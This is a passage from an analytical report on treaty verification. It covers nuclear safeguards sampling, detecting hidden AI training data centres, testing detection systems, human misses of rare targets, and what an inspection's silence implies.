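The inspectors do not know D, the number of falsified containers, because the violator chooses it. Suppose that each container should hold 2 kg of plutonium and the violator needs 8 kg. Emptying four containers leaves only four falsified ones for the inspectors to find. Taking a little from many containers makes the inspectors more likely to pick a falsified one but less likely to recognise it.

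| Containers falsified | Missing from each | Containers to sample | Largest usable measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 106 | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 52 | 10% |
| 40 | 10% | 15 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 4% | 6 | 0.9% |

*Sample sizes for a 95% chance of including a falsified container. The last column gives the standard deviation at which inspectors would recognise one at least 95% of the time.*

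The last column uses the IAEA's rule, which flags an item if its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared value. Inspectors can cover the whole range by checking many containers with a quick, crude instrument and a few with a slow, precise one. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that the agency may use up to three methods on one group of similar items. The agency calculates the detection probability for every plausible number of falsified items and reports the lowest.

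Analysts used to calculate this worst case for one group at a time, but a violator could take part of the material from each of several groups. Bevill and colleagues calculated the effect for an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. The natural uranium had the lowest detection probability of any single group, at 13.2%. The violator's best plan, however, was to avoid that group and take about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium, which reduced the detection probability to 11.2%.

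The plan works because one enriched cylinder contains 80% of a significant quantity. Inspectors measured 44 of the 500 cylinders, so the chance of picking that one was only 8.8%. Taking the remaining 20% from a second enriched cylinder would have risked inspectors picking that one too, whereas taking it from the depleted uranium added a risk of only 2.6%.

In a plutonium example with four groups, the detection probability was at least 90.8% when material was taken from a single group, but 84.6% when it was divided among groups in the way that was hardest to detect. Dividing the material raised the highest chance of a miss by two thirds, from 9.2% to 15.4%. The lowest detection probability may be slightly below 84.6%, because the program tried only a limited number of ways to divide the material. Avenhaus and Jaech's overall material balance protects against losses divided over time, but a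 plan that samples each group separately has no similar protection against losses divided among groups. Bevill and colleagues suggest using the combined detection probability to move inspection effort between groups.

### Hidden data centres

The same methods apply to the newer problem of verifying limits on the development of the most powerful AI models. Several proposed international agreements would impose such limits, mainly by controlling the specialised chips needed to train the models. Inspectors would have to check what known data centres do and look for hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to cover the whole task.

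| Layer | Undeclared work at a known data centre | Hidden data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of what they run | Chips refuse to run prohibited work | Flaws in the chips; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data sent between chips does not fit the declared work | Locked, tamper-proof servers | The fastest connections are hard to tap |
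| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Chips use more power than the declared work needs | Records of where each chip is | Small violations fit within the measurement error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report the work | Staff, builders or suppliers report the site | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
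| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages | Spies or intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that states could start soonest with the three layers that rely on people.

A violator will choose the part of the task where detection is least likely. If the layers together would detect 95% of violations at known data centres but only 60% of hidden data centres, the violator will build a hidden one, and the system's detection probability will be 60%. The violator might do better still by dividing the work between known and hidden sites, as with Bevill and colleagues' groups of uranium cylinders. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

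Six layers protect much less if they fail together. If each has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 98%. If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, that chance drops to 75%, even if the two groups are independent of each other.

The technical layers share a weakness against hidden data centres because they depend on knowing where the chips went. Locked chips and servers work only if someone has dealt with the older ones without locks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Training on large numbers of consumer devices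 would also undermine the technical layers, which focus on AI chips.

The layers that rely on people all become weaker if a project needs fewer people. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce such numbers. However, these layers strengthen the technical ones, because disabling security features in chips takes engineers, any of whom could reveal it.

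Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smaller data centres are much harder to recognise in these images. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, consumes about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for such a small building. One with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. In one trial, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Aerial photographs and power records also become less useful as data centres get smaller, so combining them with satellite images helps least with small sites. The 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

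### Finding a network of small sites

A violator could therefore divide the training among many small sites. Parshall considers sites with 16 H100s. Each site would use about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. A site with its own electricity meter would be easy to find because its demand would stay constant around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had a similarly constant demand. The violator could hide the chips better by placing them at a large business and powering them through its meter. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide them, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States.

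A training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is within the range of limits in recent proposals, would need about 130 such sites to finish in two years. The formula for sampling containers also works here. With N = 235,000, D = 130 and β = 5%, inspectors would have to visit about 5,400 randomly chosen hosts, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Power records make this feasible by narrowing the set of buildings to sample from. Without them, inspectors would have to choose among all 5.9 million commercial buildings in the country and make about 67,000 visits a year.

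Smaller training runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to find it. The estimates also assume that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit a hidden site. If they overlooked the chips half the time, they would need twice as many visits. In a case less favourable to inspectors, where small sites can hide inside much larger businesses, Parshall estimates that finding the 10^26 run would take about 6,700 visits a year.

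Dividing the work among more sites also involves more people. Each site needs a host, an electrician, an internet connection and occasional repairs. If each site has a 2% chance of being reported, independent of the others, the chance of at least one report from 130 sites is 93%.

These calculations apply when a government is looking for a company that is breaking the rules on its territory. They assume that the power records are accurate and that the violator does not generate its own electricity. A government that breaks an agreement could falsify the records, use generators and put the chips on military bases, where inspectors cannot make random visits and staff are less likely to reveal violations. Other states would then depend much more on chip records, their own intelligence and a right to inspect the bases.

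## Testing the system and judging what silence shows

To decide how many sites to inspect, an agency needs to know what share of violations its system detects. It has to simulate violations in the data or stage them on the ground to measure this, and count how many the system detects. Real violations are too rare to use, and the agency never learns how many of them it missed.

### Creating violations to find

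One method is to inject a known signal into real records, as Carmichael's group did with explosions and earthquakes. *1st Nuclear Explosion Signal Screening Open Inter-Comparison Exercise 2021* (Maurer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from a nuclear test. Civil nuclear plants release it too, so analysts have to judge whether a reading fits that background. The organisers added xenon from 424 hypothetical one-kiloton explosions to real readings from 2014. The explosions were set on eight dates at each of 53 locations.

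Injecting test signals overestimates the detection rate if real violations leave weaker or less familiar traces than the injected ones. All 136 simulated underground explosions in the xenon exercise released 10% of their gas 24 hours after detonation, so the exercise could not measure how often analysts would find an explosion that leaked 0.1%. Injected signals also enter the data after the sensor, so the test does not cover blocked filters or broken detectors.

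If no suitable recording exists, engineers can generate the whole scene on a computer. Synthetic images tend to lack the glare and clutter of a real plant, which makes objects easier to find. An agency can estimate how much this inflates scores by testing the detector on an ordinary object in both synthetic and real images. If it finds 95% of synthetic fuel containers but only 80% of real ones, its score on synthetic violations is probably too high as well.

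Both methods test only the violations the developers thought of. A separate team told to hide something may think of others. Ross, Steinberg and colleagues describe such exercises for the national centres that analyse test-ban data. In 2019 the organisers altered recordings of a shallow earthquake at Lake Constance to look like an explosion. In the accompanying scenario, a fictional state called Raetia deliberately released radioactive particles at a reactor and reported the incident, to distract from the xenon produced by its nuclear test.

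Participants in an exercise know that there is probably something to find, so they search harder than they would on an ordinary day. Organisers can reduce this problem by running some rounds in which nobody has hidden anything. The team hiding the activity also has less time and money than a state would. A field exercise may not aim to measure detection. After the test-ban organisation rehearsed an on-site inspection in 2014, the head of the evaluation team called it successful "on its own terms", according to Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). A team can follow every procedure well and still have a low chance of finding a small, well-hidden explosion.

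Agencies can also keep some real sites secret from the developers until the final test, so that the developers can't adjust the software to fit it. Suppose developers try 200 detectors on 16 known sites, and each has a true detection rate of 80%. If the errors are independent, about six detectors will find all 16 sites by luck, and the developers will be tempted to report one of those. But even the detection rate measured on withheld sites is too high, because somebody has already found those sites.

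Some equipment has to be tested at a working plant. The National Academies report that US spending on field tests of monitoring rose from $61 million in 2017 to $91 million in 2020. But unattended monitors are hard to test in the United States because its commercial nuclear industry has shrunk, and the On-Line Enrichment Monitor had its field trial at a plant in the Netherlands. A trial with a cooperative operator shows that a device works, but not that it would work if the operator tried to make it fail.

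### Which figures to demand

Average accuracy is almost useless for judging the results. If one record in a million contains a violation, software that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate. The average detection probability across several kinds of violation is a better measure but can still mislead, as these invented results show. The false alarm probability is 0.1% in both years.

| Violation tested, 200 trials each | Detected last year | Detected this year |
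|---|---|---|
| Large new plant in open country | 90% | 97% |
| The same plant beside a factory | 76% | 88% |
| Work spread over ten small sites | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 70% | 72% |

The average has risen, but a violator who knows the system would spread the work over small sites, where detection has fallen by 13 percentage points. An agency planning against such a violator should assume a detection probability of 31%. It should therefore ask for a separate detection probability for each site size and strategy, all at the same false alarm probability, and judge the system by the lowest.

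If a system detects all of 29 independent test violations, we can say with 95% confidence that its detection probability is at least 90%. For 99%, it would have to detect 299 in a row. These numbers apply to each strategy separately, so thorough testing requires many trials.

The tests also need repeating because cameras age, plants change their routines and violators learn. If concealment improves as quickly as in the faster cases of Allison and Herzog's model, a detection rate measured three years ago may now be far too high. Injecting a few test violations every month would reveal a decline early.

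### How often people miss rare targets

Testing the software alone doesn't show whether analysts will notice the violations it passes on to them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports how often 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital missed cancers. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the radiologists' regular work. About 1% of all cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later examined the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

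In the second session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in routine work, so those seven were clearly visible. The radiologists knew that this session was a study, which may explain part of the difference. With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in routine work could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Even so, an announced exercise in arms control probably resembles the study session, while the agency needs to know the miss rate in routine work.

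Rarer targets are even harder to spot. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the prohibited items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In a simulation of surveillance with several cameras, people missed about 45% of threats when there were only two in two hours (FMLink, *Carnegie Mellon*, 2013). Treaty violations are much rarer than the targets in either study.

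In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. When targets are rare, people become much more inclined to say there is none, but their ability to tell a target from other objects hardly changes. In effect, they unintentionally raise their alarm threshold. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

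Telling people after every image whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Planting known targets can counteract it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave 102 students 250 search displays, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 displays with known targets helped the students find more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. Airport scanners already project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

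However, when students searched for two kinds of target, planting one kind mostly helped them find that kind. An agency that plants only images of missing casks may teach its inspectors to look only for missing casks, so it should vary what it plants. It should also consider having a second person screen each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than double screening did.

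### How software advice changes what people see

Most reviewers will see images that software has already marked. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people correct such software when it is wrong. Online participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 120 cloudy images, 60% of which contained one. Without help, they found about 74% of the targets. In four more experiments, simulated software drew a box around the supposed target, and the researchers controlled how often it was wrong.

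Even software that was right only half the time improved overall results. But participants often accepted its mistakes, especially when it failed to mark a target.

| Experiment, with software that was right 90% of the time | False alarms that people rejected | Missed targets that people found |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a record of high-quality work | 89% | 52% |
| Other workers, equal numbers of both errors | 62% | 36% |
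| Told that images without a target matter most | 58% | 38% |
| Warned to look out for missed targets | 44% | 32% |

*From Matzen and colleagues.*

Participants could reject a false alarm by looking only inside the box, but to find a missed target they had to search the whole image, and many did not. Warning them about missed targets did not help. Telling them that images without a target mattered most did help when the software was right 70% of the time. They then found 51% of the missed targets, compared with 28% under a general instruction to do well, and seem to have spent longer on the images without a box.

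This dependence weakens a combined system. Suppose software marks 90% of violations, and analysts accept all the correct marks. If analysts found 74% of the remaining violations, the same rate as people working without software, the combined system would miss 2.6% of all violations. If they find only 36%, the system misses 6.4%. An agency that tests its software and its analysts separately will therefore overestimate how many violations they catch together.

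The participants were paid $2 and had little reason to try hard, so inspectors may do better. But inspectors have to look for very rare targets, while targets were common in this experiment. Some of the percentages are also based on only four errors per person.

*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, repeated the test with a task closer to safeguards, in which participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power plants in photographs. The software advising them was right 80% of the time. Novices did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, while a small group of nuclear experts did no worse. The experts may lose that advantage when they review unfamiliar equipment.

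Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting a low threshold, since people correct false alarms more easily than misses. That makes sense for a camera recording with a few dozen events. In a search of a million image tiles, however, a lower threshold could add thousands of false alarms, and analysts who reject many harmless tiles in a row become more likely to reject one that shows prohibited activity. For a search that large, the agency would do better to have some analysts search a sample of images without seeing the software's marks.

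### What the absence of an alarm proves

Once an agency knows its system's detection probability, it can calculate how likely a violation is when the system stays silent. For example, if the evidence so far suggests a 10% chance of a violation, about 100 of 1,000 such cases will contain one. A system that detects 97% of violations stays silent in three of those 100 cases. It also stays silent in the other 900, apart from a few false alarms that this calculation ignores. A violation is then present in three of 903 silent cases, or 0.3%. If the system detects only 37% of violations, it stays silent in 63 of the 100, and the remaining probability is 63 in 963, or 6.5%.

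The general formula, with p for the probability beforehand, d for the detection probability and f for the false alarm probability, is

probability after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Probability beforehand | After silence, d = 97% | After silence, d = 90% | After silence, d = 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 9.1% | 39% |

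In the earthquake study, the probability of detecting a 1.7-ton explosion was 97% in quiet conditions and 37% when it coincided with an earthquake. If somebody alleges a test of that size at a stated time, the monitor's silence almost rules it out when the monitor's records show no earthquake nearby, but is only weak evidence against it when they show one. The calculation doesn't apply to a smaller explosion in either case, because the detection probability would be lower.

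The value of d has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the final decision. If a sensor and its software pass on 97% of violations but analysts miss 30% of what they receive, d is 68%, and silence lowers a 10% probability of a violation only to 3.4%. Silence while the sensor was not working provides no evidence.

A longer silence is stronger evidence only if the system gets a new chance to detect a violation each year. If d is 37% a year and the chances are independent, ten silent years would lower the probability of a continuing violation from 10% to about 0.1%. But if a plant is underground and no sensor can detect it, ten silent years are no stronger evidence than one.

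### How much certainty a treaty needs

Silence never lowers the probability of a violation to zero, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave the usual American answer in 1988 when he said that verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

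By this standard, a system may miss small violations and still be good enough. Suppose monitors have a 5% chance each year of finding any one illegal missile. They would probably miss a single missile but would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of 50, if the chances are independent. The chances would not be independent if all 50 were in one tunnel, because monitors would find either all of them or none.

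The time allowed for detection depends on the violation. Detection within two years may be soon enough if illegal missiles take five years to build, but too late if a state can load spare warheads onto existing missiles in months. The standard fits a complete nuclear test ban less well, since any test breaks the treaty but a very small one may bring little military benefit.

No verification system can provide the assurance some governments and legislators want against every violation they can imagine. Trying to provide it would require inspections so intrusive that the other side would refuse them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, similarly notes that verification problems could make AI agreements infeasible even if states agreed on the rules. Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, though they accept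 that governments cannot ignore the worst cases when the stakes are this high. They regard politics, rather than technology, as the main obstacle to strong verification.

A government deciding whether to accept a treaty should compare the risk under the treaty with the risk without one. If it rejects a treaty because monitors would detect only 60% of violations, it usually ends up with even less monitoring, and the other side no longer has a limit to respect.

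Sceptics reasonably reply that the 60% is itself too hopeful, because tests measure detection only of the concealment methods that testers know about. A 1990 test of the world's monitoring systems would probably not have included electromagnetic separation, the enrichment method Iraq was then using.

An agency can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose it has measured a detection probability of 97% but thinks there is a 10% chance that a violator has found a method its sensors cannot detect at all. The probability of missing a violation is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 12.7%. If the agency initially put the probability of a violation at 10%, silence lowers it to 1.4%, compared with 0.3% without the doubt. Further silence cannot lower it below 1.1%.

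The sceptics are right about the numbers, but that does not justify demanding ever higher scores on the same tests. In the example, raising the measured detection probability from 97% to 99.9% would lower the remaining risk only from 1.4% to 1.1%. Instead, adding a separate source, such as informants, with a 50% chance of revealing any violation would lower it to 0.7%. The 10% is a guess, and governments will disagree about it, but the separate source helps more for any guess of roughly that size.

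### Evidence that other states will accept

An agency that is convinced of a violation still has to convince governments, including some that are friendly with the accused. Traditional verification made this easier because it could rely on measurements that any trained expert could check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

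Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no equally accepted way to establish what an AI system will do. They discuss limits on military AI, but the same problem affects AI used for verification. A neural network's score of 0.98 for "missile site" is not a physical measurement, and the accused state can fairly ask how often the network gives fish farms the same score.

Bolat and Saimova (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies*, set out the conditions machine findings would have to meet before they could have legal consequences. The data must be authenticated, with an unbroken record of who handled them, and outsiders must be able to audit how the system reached its result. The accused state must have a chance to challenge both the data and the analysis. They give particular attention to drones, because someone who falsifies a drone's satellite navigation signal can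 attach a genuine image to the wrong place.

Courts have already dealt with similar evidence:

- In a 2016 case, the International Criminal Court accepted satellite images as part of a larger body of evidence, with corroboration and expert review.
- In 2015 Iowa's supreme court upheld fines based on automatic speed cameras, under a system that let the accused contest the evidence.
- In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a secret commercial algorithm when sentencing, but only as one factor among others and with warnings about its limits.

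These courts could order disclosure and impose a decision. But arms control disputes seldom reach a court, so a state that distrusts the evidence can reject it. An agency therefore has good reason to use AI to find a suspicious site but to base any accusation on evidence people can examine, such as the original image, a broken seal or a swipe sample that several laboratories have analysed. The accused state then has to respond to that evidence, and its objections to the software matter much less.

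Sometimes an accusation depends on the software's result, for example when a weak signal emerges only from thousands of records. The agency should then keep the raw data and the exact version of the model, and report the model's measured error rates for that kind of case. Experts from several states, including the accused, could rerun the analysis under supervision. The agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of the model in advance, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model, to show that nobody adjusted it to produce the accusation. The fingerprint would not reveal the threshold or the weaknesses a violator might exploit.

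Evidence from national technical means is harder to share than seismic recordings because sharing it can expose secret satellites. In the dispute over Lop Nur, outside seismologists could examine recordings, but these did not settle the matter, so other governments could still doubt the accusation.
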